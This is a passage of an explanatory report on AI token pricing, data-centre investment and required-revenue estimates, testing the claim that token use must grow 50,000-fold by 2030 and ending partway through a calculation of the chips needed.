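# Token Growth and the Return on AI Investment: Required Demand, Usage Limits and Subsidised Prices

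## Tokens, pricing plans and the money invested

Large language models are AI systems that read and write text. The companies that run them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, measure use in tokens, which are small units of text, and charge many customers by the token. Producing tokens takes data centres full of specialised chips, and a handful of technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year building these centres. Investors and analysts disagree about whether token sales can repay that money, and about how much token use would have to grow by 2030 for them to do so.

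### Tokens and their prices

A token is a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. It is about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word, according to the rule of thumb in Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for the Claude models. An average web page is roughly 2,500 tokens and a long research paper 125,000. Models also handle images as tokens.

Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, has two stages that differ in cost, as Rolfes (2026) explains in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a research note for the investment data firm PitchBook. In the first stage, the model reads the prompt in a single pass, processing all its tokens in parallel. In the second, it writes the response one token at a time, and for each new token the chips must fetch the entire model from memory again, along with a stored record of the conversation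 so far. Writing is therefore slow and ties up the fastest and scarcest kind of memory. Providers reduce the cost by processing many customers' requests together, so that one fetch of the model serves all of them. Their cost per token depends largely on how well they fill these batches.

A third category, cached input, covers text that the model has already processed. If a customer sends the same long document with every question, the provider can keep the processed version for a few minutes and avoid repeating most of the work. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, then a small fraction of the normal price each time the text is reused.

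The table gives Anthropic's prices in dollars per million tokens. The top row comes from *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for Anthropic's newest frontier model (one of the most capable models on sale at a given time). The other rows come from Anthropic's October 2026 price list.

| Model | Input | Cached input (reuse) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |
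| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.20 | $10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $0.10 | $5 |

OpenAI's prices follow the same pattern, with *GPT-6 Astra* listed at $10 for input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. Rolfes attributes the gap between input and output prices to physics rather than a choice about margin. Physics does explain why output is more expensive, but the size of the gap looks like a commercial convention, because the output price is exactly five times the input price on every row of the table, while the true cost ratio must vary with the model, the prompt length and how full the batch is.

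### How providers charge

Most people who use a chatbot never see these prices. Many use a free tier, which the provider funds from advertising, other businesses or investors' money. Others pay a flat subscription fee, typically near $20 a month, and can use the chatbot up to a usage limit that the provider sets for a given period. Anthropic sells Pro, Max and Ultra subscriptions to individuals and Team and Enterprise subscriptions to organisations. Because the fee is flat, the provider earns less per token from subscribers who use the plan more heavily. A subscriber paying $20 a month who uses 10 million tokens in that month pays $2 per million, while one who uses 100 million pays 20 cents per million.

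Software developers and businesses mostly pay for each token, which is called metered pricing. The same model can have several prices. Opus 5.5 output costs $20 per million tokens at the standard rate, $10 if the customer lets Anthropic process the job later in bulk, and $40 for faster service. Keeping the work inside the United States adds 10%.

Anthropic negotiates volume discounts with large customers case by case and does not publish them. It also sells through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and in some of these arrangements the cloud provider bills the customer. Outsiders can therefore learn from the price list what a small customer pays per token, but they can only estimate the average revenue per token.

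### Why agents and reasoning models use so many tokens

A thirty-word question with a three-hundred-word answer takes about 440 tokens. An agent is a model that repeatedly plans, calls a tool such as a web search, and reads the result. Rolfes uses 72,000 tokens as a representative figure for an agent's single attempt at an office task, about 160 times as many as the question and answer.

Most of the multiplication in tokens comes from re-reading. The model retains nothing between steps, so the software around it must resend the whole history each time. A ten-step task processes its opening context ten times, as Oz points out in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*, and the bill grows with the square of the session's length. If each step adds 5,000 tokens to the history, the model reads 5,000 tokens at the first step, 10,000 at the second and so on. That totals 275,000 tokens over ten steps and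 about 25 million over a hundred, which is nearly a hundred times the tokens for ten times the steps.

The cost rises much less steeply because nearly all of those tokens are repeats. At Opus 5.5 prices, the hundred-step session's input would cost $101 without caching. With caching, it costs $7.45: $2.50 to read and store the 500,000 tokens of new text, and $4.95 for the 24.75 million repeated tokens. Caching thus lowers the average input price from $4 to about 30 cents per million tokens, with no change in list prices. A large and growing token count can therefore consist mostly of the cheapest tokens sold.

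Tools also add tokens. Anthropic's browser tool puts about 6,600 tokens of instructions into a request before the agent opens a page, and every page or screenshot is then added to the history. Failed attempts use tokens too. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, so a two-in-three success rate means 50% more tokens per finished task. An agent can also direct other agents, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand.

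Reasoning models produce many more output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. They write out long reasoning before they answer, and the provider charges for it as output even when the user never sees it. Customers can often set how much reasoning the model does. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 wrote 218 million output tokens on a standard set of tests at its maximum setting and about a tenth of that at its lowest.

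### Three costs and who bears them

The first cost is that of serving requests, which consists mainly of chip time and electricity and rises with every token. The model developer bears this cost whether or not the user pays. Bajarin (2026) observes in *The Inference Payback* that free queries, discounted bulk jobs and a company's own internal tests all use computing capacity, but only some of that use brings in revenue. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting only this direct cost of serving customers.

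Training the next model is a separate expense. The developer pays it before the model brings in any revenue, and the amount does not depend on how many tokens the developer later sells. A developer can make money on every token and still lose money over the year because it is training a larger successor.

The third cost, building data centres, falls on a wider group. Google and Meta develop models and also own data centres. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their capacity from cloud companies, often under a compute commitment, a contract to pay for capacity in future years that may bind them even if they do not use it. The cloud companies also rent some of their buildings. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the industry's spending, Meta will fund 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will start paying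 rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Other investors are funding the remaining $33 billion or so. Lenders, in turn, finance the owners of the buildings. Rolfes regards private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, as the marginal source of money for AI, and notes that Anthropic raised $34.5 billion of debt in June 2026 for Google-designed chips.

Adding the three costs together would count some money twice. When Anthropic rents chips from Google, the rent is a serving or training cost for Anthropic and revenue for Google, which uses it to recover what it spent on the chips. A healthy margin at one level also does not guarantee a return at another, since a developer that rents chips at a low price may prosper while their owner does not.

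The costs also reach the accounts at different times, because a company spreads the price of a building or a server over its useful life, as depreciation. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 but charged only $8.4 billion of depreciation against its profits (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Its operating profit could therefore rise by 30% in a quarter when it spent more cash than it took in. Most of the remaining charges will come fairly soon. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of around six years, so Alphabet needs to recover their cost by the early 2030s. The other 35% went on data centres, which last between seven and forty years.

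### The scale of the investment

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as these. Fitzgerald collects the plans that the four largest spenders have announced for 2026:

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
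| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and more than $515 billion in the first three quarters. Dubach includes Oracle, a smaller cloud company that has borrowed heavily to build, and puts the nine-month total at $560 billion. Amazon and Google have both told investors to expect spending to rise significantly in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely that year.

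Not all of this spending goes to AI capacity. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division, which also runs ordinary websites and databases. The totals are therefore an upper bound on what these companies are putting into AI directly, though they exclude spending by landlords and smaller cloud companies.

Until recently the largest companies could pay for all of this investment from their existing businesses, but they now have little cash left over. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion for the four companies combined in the twelve months to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares that quarter and bought back no stock.

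Future commitments are larger still. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in contracts at the same five companies, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026): $1.3 trillion in leases that have not yet begun and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Alphabet has the most, nearly eight times its total a year ago. Its quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running beyond 2031, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). Meta has more than $800 billion, almost half of it data centre rent payable over as long as thirty years.

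The $3 trillion shows how much of their spending the companies have already signed for, whatever happens to demand. It cannot be compared directly with yearly capital expenditure, because it covers decades in some cases and a few months in others. Much of it will also become capital expenditure in 2027 and later, so adding it to the plans for those years would count that part twice. The total includes some items that have little to do with AI, such as Meta's consumer headsets and Amazon's licences for films and other content, and it omits existing leases and debt.

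### Price times quantity

OpenAI works out a metered bill by multiplying the number of tokens in each category by that category's price and adding up the results. A provider's whole token revenue, R, is the same sum over everything it sells:

R = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

Here each q is a quantity of tokens and each p is what the provider earns per token. For metered output, p is the price after any discount. For a flat subscription, it is the monthly fees divided by the tokens subscribers used, and for a free tier without advertising, it is zero.

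The blended price, P, is revenue, R, divided by the total number of tokens, Q. Growth in revenue therefore equals the growth in tokens multiplied by the change in the blended price. In Dubach's example, a tenfold fall in price and a tenfold rise in volume leave revenue unchanged. If revenue has to grow tenfold while the blended price falls to a fifth, token use has to grow fiftyfold. Any figure for the required growth in tokens, including the projection of at least 50,000-fold by 2030, depends on an assumption about price, even if it is unstated.

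The blended price can also fall when no listed price changes. This happens when customers move from short chats to long agent sessions with a lot of cached input, or when free use grows faster than paid use. In Anthropic's worked example, a coding session uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens on an older model, Opus 5, at $5 and $25 per million. The tokens cost 62.5 cents, a blended price of $9.62 per million. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the same number of tokens costs 44.5 cents, which lowers the blended price to $6.85 per million and Anthropic's revenue by 29%.

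## The argument that token use must grow at least 50,000-fold

The 50,000-fold figure comes from Will Sommer, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Gartner, and Hayden Field reported it in The Verge in April 2026. Sommer starts with the money going into data centres and works out the token sales needed to repay it. He does not predict that token use will grow this much.

### From investment to tokens

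Sommer begins with $6.3 trillion of investment in AI data centres from 2024 to 2029. Investors could have put that money elsewhere, so they want it back with a return. Sommer uses thresholds of 25%, 12% and 7% for the return on invested capital (yearly operating profit after tax as a share of the capital invested). Even the minimum, 7%, requires close to $7 trillion of cumulative revenue.

Spread evenly over six years, the required revenue would be about $1.2 trillion a year. AI revenue was far below that in the early years, so the later years have to make up the shortfall. Sommer estimates that revenue would have to reach nearly $2 trillion a year by the end of the period.

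He then converts dollars into tokens. He estimates that the world now uses 100 to 200 quadrillion tokens a year, a quadrillion being a million billion. The required revenue would take 10 sextillion tokens a year (a 1 followed by 22 zeros), at an implied price of about a fiftieth of a cent per million. The growth multiple is future yearly use divided by present yearly use:

10²² ÷ (2 × 10¹⁷) = 50,000

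The multiple is at least 50,000 because that figure uses the high estimate of present use, and the low estimate gives 100,000. In July Sommer told CIO Dive (2026) that global use was about 300 trillion tokens a day, or 110 quadrillion a year, which puts the multiple near 91,000. He also estimated that use was growing by 500 to 600% a year, a six- or sevenfold rise. To grow 50,000-fold in four years, use would have to rise about fifteenfold every year.

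The argument holds even if AI is popular and useful, because investors can still lose money by building too much capacity, and the largest companies have already signed more than $3 trillion of contracts. Payments between AI companies do not change this, since investors lose their money unless it eventually comes from customers. This reasoning applies to revenue in dollars, whatever a token costs. The token figure is less certain because it also depends on a price for 2029 or 2030, and Gartner (2026) itself expects the cost of running a large model to fall by over 90% between 2025 and 2030.

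### How investment becomes required revenue

Required revenue is the yearly revenue that would give investors a stated return on their capital. If it is the same every year, the formula is the one that banks use for mortgage payments:

A = C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

A is the yearly amount, C the capital invested, r the yearly return and n the number of years over which the assets earn money.

For a $1 trillion investment with a 10% return over five years, the formula gives annual payments of about $264 billion. In the first year, $100 billion is the investors' return and $164 billion repays capital, leaving $836 billion outstanding. The second year's return is therefore $84 billion, so more of the payment goes towards capital. The fifth payment repays the remaining capital. If the assets last seven years, $205 billion a year is enough, although investors receive more in total because they wait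 longer.

These amounts exclude what a data centre's owner pays for electricity, repairs, staff and tax. If such costs took 40 cents of every dollar of revenue, the five-year case would need $440 billion a year instead of $264 billion.

The table applies the formula to $1 trillion at Sommer's three thresholds and at 10%. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year, before running costs.

| Return | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years | 20 years |
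|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 381 | 244 | 186 | 94 |
| 10% | 402 | 264 | 205 | 117 |
| 12% | 416 | 277 | 219 | 134 |
| 25% | 512 | 372 | 316 | 253 |

For short-lived equipment, asset life affects the requirement more than the choice of return does. With a five-year life, going from the lowest return threshold to the highest raises the requirement by about half. At a 7% return, cutting the life from seven years to three doubles it.

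The assets in a data centre have very different lifespans. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper by Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) for the Brookings Institution, puts the cost of an AI campus at $41 billion per gigawatt of capacity, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment and one-third for property and power infrastructure. If the equipment lasts five years and the rest twenty, a $1 trillion investment must generate about $215 billion a year to earn a 10% return. If the equipment lasts only three years, it must generate $307 billion a year.

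Sommer's total looks low beside these results. To return 7% a year over five years, an investment of $6.3 trillion would have to bring in about $7.7 trillion before running costs. His "close to $7 trillion" is nearer to $6.7 trillion, the investment plus 7% counted once. His test is strict about timing, however, because it requires all the money by about the end of 2029, when chips bought that year would have barely started to earn. His figure is a reasonable order of magnitude, but it does not establish how much revenue a 7% yearly return would require.

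### How long the chips last

Alphabet depreciates its servers over about six years, but that period is an accounting choice, and the servers' economic life may be shorter. A working chip is no longer worth running once it earns less than its electricity costs, or once a newer chip could earn more from the same power supply.

In *AI's $600B Question*, published in June 2024, David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital argued that buyers of AI chips were overestimating what the chips would be worth in three or four years. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had announced a model with 2.5 times the performance of its predecessor for 25% more money, which halves the cost of a given amount of computing. Anyone renting out the older chips would have to compete with that. Cahn agreed with critics who compared data centres to railways, which are built before the traffic arrives, but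 pointed out that a railway's owner often has a local monopoly. Computing time is a commodity rented by the hour, and he expected competition to drive its price down towards the cost of running the chips, as happens with airline seats.

When prices fall, owners of AI chips must earn more of their money early. If competition cuts a chip's earnings by 30% a year, an owner who wants to recover $1 trillion over five years with a 10% annual return needs $447 billion in the first year, falling to $107 billion in the fifth. An owner who spends the first year waiting for customers loses the year in which the chips would have earned the most.

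Scarcity, however, supports the price of older chips, which do not have to compete with cheap new ones. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *How is AI being monetized*, published in January 2026, reports that the largest cloud companies expected demand to strain supply throughout the year. Cahn wrote in July that memory prices and construction costs had sharply raised the cost of new capacity. Both conditions would reverse if supply caught up, and by then the companies will own far more chips.

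### Other estimates of required revenue

Cahn's calculation is the oldest and simplest of those in wide use. In Sequoia Capital's *AI's $200B Question* (September 2023), he doubled Nvidia's $50 billion of yearly chip sales to cover the other costs of a data centre, then doubled the total again so that the business using the chips could earn a 50% margin. The result was $200 billion, and by June 2024 the same steps gave $600 billion. The latest version, *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026), starts from roughly $750 billion of data centre spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 and doubles it to $1.5 trillion.

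This figure is revenue over the lifetime of one year's purchases, so it is not comparable with a yearly target. For all purchases since the launch of ChatGPT, Cahn's total is roughly $3 trillion. The method doesn't specify an asset life or a rate of return. In 2023 the 50% margin in its second doubling left nothing for the cloud company, as Cahn acknowledged, but in 2026 that margin has to cover both the cloud company and the business selling the AI product. If each needed a 50% margin, the method would give $3 trillion for a single year's spending. Cahn expects the version based on Nvidia's sales to become too low because it omits other designers' chips and the rising cost of memory.

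*How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), by the consulting firm Bain, estimates that meeting demand in 2030 would take about $500 billion of capital expenditure a year. Based on cloud companies' accounts, Bain assumes that they can sustain about $1 of capital expenditure for every $4 of revenue, and concludes that the industry would need $2 trillion of revenue a year. Even if companies moved all the computing they still run on their own premises to the cloud, and reinvested the money AI saved them on sales, marketing, customer support and research, the industry would still be $800 billion short.

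Bain's ratio is demanding. By the mortgage formula, a company that spends $500 billion every year on assets that last five years needs about $660 billion a year to recover its investment and earn a 10% return. The remaining $1.3 trillion or so has to cover the running costs, salaries, research and profits of a normal cloud business. AI computing may not need so much, since chips make up a larger share of its costs.

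A year later, Bain tripled its estimate of the revenue the industry needs to $6 trillion a year by 2031, based on infrastructure spending of up to $1.5 trillion a year, according to The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026). The ratio of revenue to spending is still four to one, so the whole increase comes from higher expected spending. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year* that productivity gains at existing companies would not cover that amount, and that the industry would need businesses that barely exist today.

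JPMorgan's estimate is much lower. In November 2025 the bank calculated that a 10% return would require about $650 billion in annual revenue, equal to $34.72 a month from every iPhone user. J.P. Morgan Asset Management describes this as the return on "current" investments, but the original wording, quoted in 3DTested's *$650 billion in annual revenue required to deliver 10 percent return*, is "modeled AI investments through 2030", with the revenue continuing "into perpetuity".

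Most of the difference comes from assuming that the $650 billion a year continues forever. JPMorgan put the investment at $5.1 trillion before it raised the figure in June 2026. A tenth of that is $510 billion, which leaves $140 billion a year to cover all running costs and replace worn-out equipment. If two-thirds of the $5.1 trillion is equipment that lasts six years, replacement alone costs about $570 billion a year. The $650 billion therefore makes sense only as money left over after those costs, and total revenue would have to be well over a trillion dollars a year.

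The June update raised the investment figure to $5.5 trillion, with $4.1 trillion of debt tied to the build-out. Estrada (2026) reports in *What bubble?* that JPMorgan nonetheless considers the spending increasingly profitable. The bank expects the largest cloud companies to have more than $900 billion of operating cash flow by 2027 and to spend over $1.1 trillion that year. Current profits are weak evidence about the return on this investment because most of the depreciation has not yet been recorded.

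In a Columbia Business School model that covers only the United States, AI capacity built by 2032 must bring in $3.55 trillion a year once it is mature, on nearly $9 trillion of investment, according to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026). That is 39 cents of yearly revenue for every dollar invested, compared with a little over 30 cents based on Sommer's April figures and 13 cents based on JPMorgan's.

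Gartner (2026) revised its numbers in October 2026 and now estimates that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion of cumulative revenue through 2030 to cover capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return. Hong (2026) reports in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* that the investment behind this estimate is $7.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030. Gartner expects at most $3.6 trillion of revenue to reach the owners, $4.9 trillion less than they need.

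The October estimate counts a narrower kind of revenue than the others. Gartner forecasts $4.4 trillion of revenue from AI software, services and consumer products by 2030, which must be a yearly figure to fit with its other numbers. It attributes no more than 30% of such revenue to the data centres, and the rest goes to the companies that sell models, applications and services. Cahn's method in effect gives the data centres 50%. At 30%, his $1.5 trillion would become $2.5 trillion.

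| Estimate | Investment | Required revenue | Revenue counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sommer, April 2026 | $6.3 trillion, 2024–2029 | Close to $7 trillion in total, nearly $2 trillion a year by the end | Token sales, in effect model providers' revenue |
| Gartner, October 2026 | $7.5 trillion, 2025–2030 | $8.5 trillion in total | Data centre owners' share |
| Cahn, July 2026 | About $750 billion, one year | $1.5 trillion over the assets' life | All spending by end customers |
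| Bain, September 2025 | $500 billion a year by 2030 | $2 trillion a year | All AI and cloud revenue |
| Bain, September 2026 | Up to $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 | $6 trillion a year | All AI revenue |
| JPMorgan, November 2025 | About $5 trillion, through 2030 | $650 billion a year, indefinitely | All AI revenue |
| Columbia model, October 2026 | Nearly $9 trillion, US only, 2025–2032 | $3.55 trillion a year at maturity | All revenue from the US capacity |

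Only Sommer's April projection converts the whole requirement into tokens, which assumes that model providers earn all of it by selling tokens. The broader measures include revenue that isn't charged by the token, such as advertising beside AI answers or sales of software with AI features. Any part of the $2 trillion that comes from these sources reduces the amount that token sales have to bring in.

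### What Sommer concludes

Sommer expects consolidation because several companies are each building as though they will supply everything from the data centre to the finished application, and the revenue he foresees will not support them all. "All of them want to be the full-stack. They can't all be," he told Dina (2026), in *AI infrastructure spending*. Neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, are the most exposed. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can cover a poor investment for years with profits from their other businesses, but a neocloud has to earn a return soon to stay in business. Gartner advises companies that build products on AI to plan for far fewer suppliers by 2030.

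Companies that survive a shake-out could still be profitable. If they bought failed rivals' data centres cheaply, the original investors would bear the loss and the new owners would need much less revenue for the same return, because C in the formula is the price the current owner paid.

Sommer also expects write-downs if revenue falls short. Suppose a company buys $1 trillion of servers and depreciates them evenly over six years. After three years, their book value is $500 billion. If the company then concludes that the servers will bring in only $200 billion over their remaining life, it has to recognise a $300 billion loss at once. Gartner estimates that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure could be exposed to such losses by the end of 2030, and more than $4 trillion through 2032.

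These amounts assume that companies keep spending at their current pace. About $6 trillion of the $7.5 trillion falls in 2027 to 2030. Companies have signed contracts for part of it but could still cancel or postpone much of the rest, which would reduce the required revenue. Some of Gartner's $4.9 trillion gap exists because equipment bought in 2029 and 2030 will keep earning revenue after 2030. Gartner does not rule out a 12% return but expects it no earlier than the end of 2032.

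Sommer's third conclusion is that AI could earn the required revenue only by being part of transactions across the whole economy. Consumer subscriptions are too small a source. By JPMorgan's yardstick, $2 trillion a year is more than $100 a month from every iPhone user, five times the usual price of a chatbot plan. Gartner expects yearly investment to reach nearly $2 trillion by 2030, which it puts at well over 1% of world output. To collect a similar sum, AI companies would need more than a cent for every dollar of goods and services the world produces. Ten sextillion tokens a year is more than three billion a day for every person alive, so software would have to produce and read almost all of them, in purchases, deliveries, insurance claims and other routine business that no person follows word by word.

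## How the required growth depends on price and efficiency

Sommer's targets of $2 trillion in revenue a year and 10 sextillion tokens imply a price of $0.0002 per million tokens. American businesses now pay about 50 cents to a dollar per million. At those prices, the same revenue would take only 10 to 40 times as many tokens as the world uses today, so most of the 50,000-fold growth comes from the low implied price.

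### The growth formula

Revenue is price times quantity, so the number of tokens that sellers need is the required revenue divided by the blended price. Dividing again by present use gives the growth multiple:

G = R ÷ (P × Q₀)

Here R is the required revenue in the target year, P is the blended price in that year, and Q₀ is the number of tokens the world now uses per year. Doubling R or halving P doubles G.

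Another way to write the formula separates growth in revenue from the change in price:

G = (R ÷ R₀) × (P₀ ÷ P)

R₀ is current revenue and P₀ is the current blended price. If the price stays the same, the second factor equals one, and token use must grow as much as revenue.

Gartner (2026) projected in July that customers would spend $64 billion on AI models and platforms in 2026, which gives a rough value for R₀. Dividing this by Sommer's July estimate of present use, 110 quadrillion tokens a year, gives a price of 58 cents per million tokens. Revenue would have to rise 31-fold to reach $2 trillion, and so would token use if the price stayed constant. Sommer's token target implies that use would have to rise about 91,000-fold, which would match $2 trillion in revenue only if the price fell by a factor of about 2,900.

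The $64 billion is only a rough guide to token revenue because it includes platform software, which vendors may not charge for by the token. Gartner expects spending on generative models to grow by 117% and spending on platforms by 37%, which implies that models account for just under $30 billion of the total. If only model spending is counted, revenue would have to grow about 70-fold. If the category leaves out chatbot subscriptions, present revenue is higher and the multiple is smaller. In both cases the multiple is far below 2,900.

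### Constant price, mix and efficiency

A projection based on current economics holds constant the price of each product, the mix of products and the efficiency of the technology. Any one of these can change without the others.

"Constant price" could refer to the price of a particular model, a given level of performance or a finished task, none of which is the blended price in the formula. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that in 2025 and 2026 the price of the same model fell by about 10% a year and the price of a given level of performance by about 52%, while the price of a finished task stopped falling because reasoning models used so many more tokens.

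The blended price depends heavily on which tokens customers buy. Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* gives the prices American companies paid in April 2026, after caching and discounts. Ramp handles corporate spending and can see its customers' AI bills.

| Model | Price paid per million tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | $0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.62 |
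| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | $1.42 |
| GPT-4o | $2.31 |

The average price across all models was 72 cents per million tokens. Premium models supplied 45.8% of the tokens and 55.9% of the cost, so they averaged about 88 cents per million, while other models averaged about 59 cents. Even with list prices unchanged, the average would rise to 88 cents if every customer moved to premium models, and the growth multiple would be 21 at Sommer's July estimate of present use. If every customer left premium models, the average would fall to 59 cents and the multiple would be 31.

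Caching has a larger effect. Sonnet 4.6 has a list price of $3 per million input tokens, but businesses paid 62 cents, a difference Ramp attributes to caching. Jobs that reuse the same instructions and documents take over 80% of their input from the cache, while jobs with new material each time take less than 20%. Switching from one kind of work to the other can therefore change the blended price severalfold.

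Efficiency also has two meanings, and the first is the number of tokens that a task takes. Suppose a customer pays $1 for a task that uses a million tokens, and a newer agent uses five million for the same task at the same price. The blended price falls from $1 to 20 cents per million tokens, so the number of tokens required to meet the provider's revenue target rises fivefold. Actual token use also rises fivefold, so the provider is no further from that target. A large growth multiple can therefore reflect an increase in tokens per task as well as a need for more sales.

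Gartner expects tokens per task to rise. In March, it estimated that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. In August, Gartner (2026) predicted that the inference cost of a multi-step agent job would rise more than fivefold through 2028, because each generation of AI needs "more, and often more expensive, tokens".

Efficiency can also mean the cost of producing a token. This cost affects the growth multiple only indirectly, when providers pass savings on to customers, because the formula uses the price customers pay.

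### Required growth at different prices

The table applies the formula to Sommer's $2 trillion and his range for current use, 100 to 200 quadrillion tokens a year. Only the bottom row matches figures Sommer gave. The other rows are calculated from his inputs and are not Gartner forecasts. The growth rates assume a four-year period. A quintillion is a billion billion.

| Blended price per million tokens | Tokens needed a year | Growth multiple | Growth each year | Growth each month |
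|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 200 quadrillion | 1 to 2 | up to 1.2-fold | up to 1.5% |
| $1 | 2 quintillion | 10 to 20 | 1.8- to 2.1-fold | 4.9 to 6.4% |
| $0.60 | 3.3 quintillion | 17 to 33 | 2.0- to 2.4-fold | 6.0 to 7.6% |
| $0.10 | 20 quintillion | 100 to 200 | 3.2- to 3.8-fold | 10 to 12% |
| $0.0002 | 10 sextillion | 50,000 to 100,000 | 15- to 18-fold | 25 to 27% |

The annual growth factor is the fourth root of the total rise over four years, and the monthly factor is the 48th root. A 20-fold rise therefore works out to about 2.1-fold a year.

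Current prices fall between the $1 row and the $0.60 row, or slightly below. The data firm Silicon Data's volume-weighted index of token prices stood just under $1 in October, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026). Ramp's index, which covers what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, was at about 63 cents. In September, OpenAI earned 48 cents per million tokens from Ramp's customers and Anthropic earned 90 cents, according to *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). The world average is probably lower than Ramp's, since it includes free chatbots and cheap Chinese models, but the 58 cents derived from Gartner's own figures suggests the difference is modest.

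Even if the whole world used only GPT-5-nano, the cheapest model on Ramp's list at 7 cents per million tokens, token use would have to grow between 143- and 286-fold, far less than 50,000-fold.

Sommer estimates that use is growing by 500 to 600% a year, or 16 to 18% a month. At that rate, use would reach the 10- to 20-fold growth in the $1 row in less than two years. After four years, it would have multiplied by 1,300 to 2,400, well beyond the growth in the $0.10 row but less than 5% of 50,000.

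Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) projects that token use will grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, to 120 quadrillion tokens a month. That is 1.44 quintillion a year, close to the figure in the $1 row. Goldman simulated common jobs for agents, such as booking travel and answering calls to a call centre, counted the tokens each job took and combined the counts with forecasts of adoption. Sellers would earn $2 trillion from 1.44 quintillion tokens at a blended price of $1.39 per million, and about $860 billion at 60 cents. Ten sextillion tokens is almost 7,000 times Goldman's annual total.

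Estimates of current use also vary. Goldman's figures imply about 60 quadrillion tokens a year, roughly half of Sommer's July number. An unsigned March analysis, SGNL Intelligence's *The Token Tsunami* (2026), uses company disclosures, chip benchmarks and chip shipments to estimate 30 to 50 trillion tokens a day, or 11 to 18 quadrillion a year. With that estimate, the $1 row would require 110- to 180-fold growth. But the estimate is hard to reconcile with the price data, because Gartner's $64 billion spread over so few tokens would be at least $3.50 per million, several times the price in any index.

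Required growth depends less on required revenue than on price, because the highest revenue estimate is about nine times the lowest, while the highest price in the table is 50,000 times the lowest. JPMorgan's $650 billion a year would reduce the growth in the $1 row to between 3- and 7-fold, and Bain's $6 trillion would raise it to between 30- and 60-fold.

### Testing the published figure

The implied price of $0.0002 per million tokens is about 1/3,000 of what businesses now pay. Even for cached input on Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheapest kind of token, Anthropic charges $0.10 per million, or 500 times as much.

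One possible explanation is that the $2 trillion refers to profit, since return on invested capital measures profit. At a 10% profit margin, model providers would need $20 trillion of revenue a year. Spread over 10 sextillion tokens, that is still only $0.002 per million tokens.

Working backwards from 50,000-fold growth gives an equally implausible figure for current spending. If use had to grow that much at a constant price to bring in $2 trillion, the world would now be spending $40 million a year on tokens. A company at the 99th percentile of AI spending among Ramp's customers spent $831,338 in April, or nearly $10 million a year at that rate, so four such companies would account for the entire world's spending.

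At current prices, token use would have to grow roughly 10- to 40-fold, although people sometimes say that current economics require 50,000-fold growth. For the 50,000-fold figure to be right, the blended price would have to fall from 60 cents to 0.02 cents in four years, a drop of about 86% every year.

Neither The Verge's account of Sommer's reasoning nor Gartner's March and August 2026 releases give a price. The March release refers clients to two fuller reports, one on falling token costs and the other on the threat that the largest models pose to software companies' profits. Either may contain the missing step. Gartner's public forecasts of falling costs do not imply a price as low as $0.0002.

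### The chips that 10 sextillion tokens would need

The calculation below separately tests whether the planned investment could produce so many tokens. It uses deliberately generous assumptions about the model and the chips.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so suppose this one uses 50 billion. Chips perform about two calculations per parameter used, or about 100 billion per token. Ten sextillion tokens a year would then take about 10³³ calculations, or 3.2 × 10²⁵ per second.

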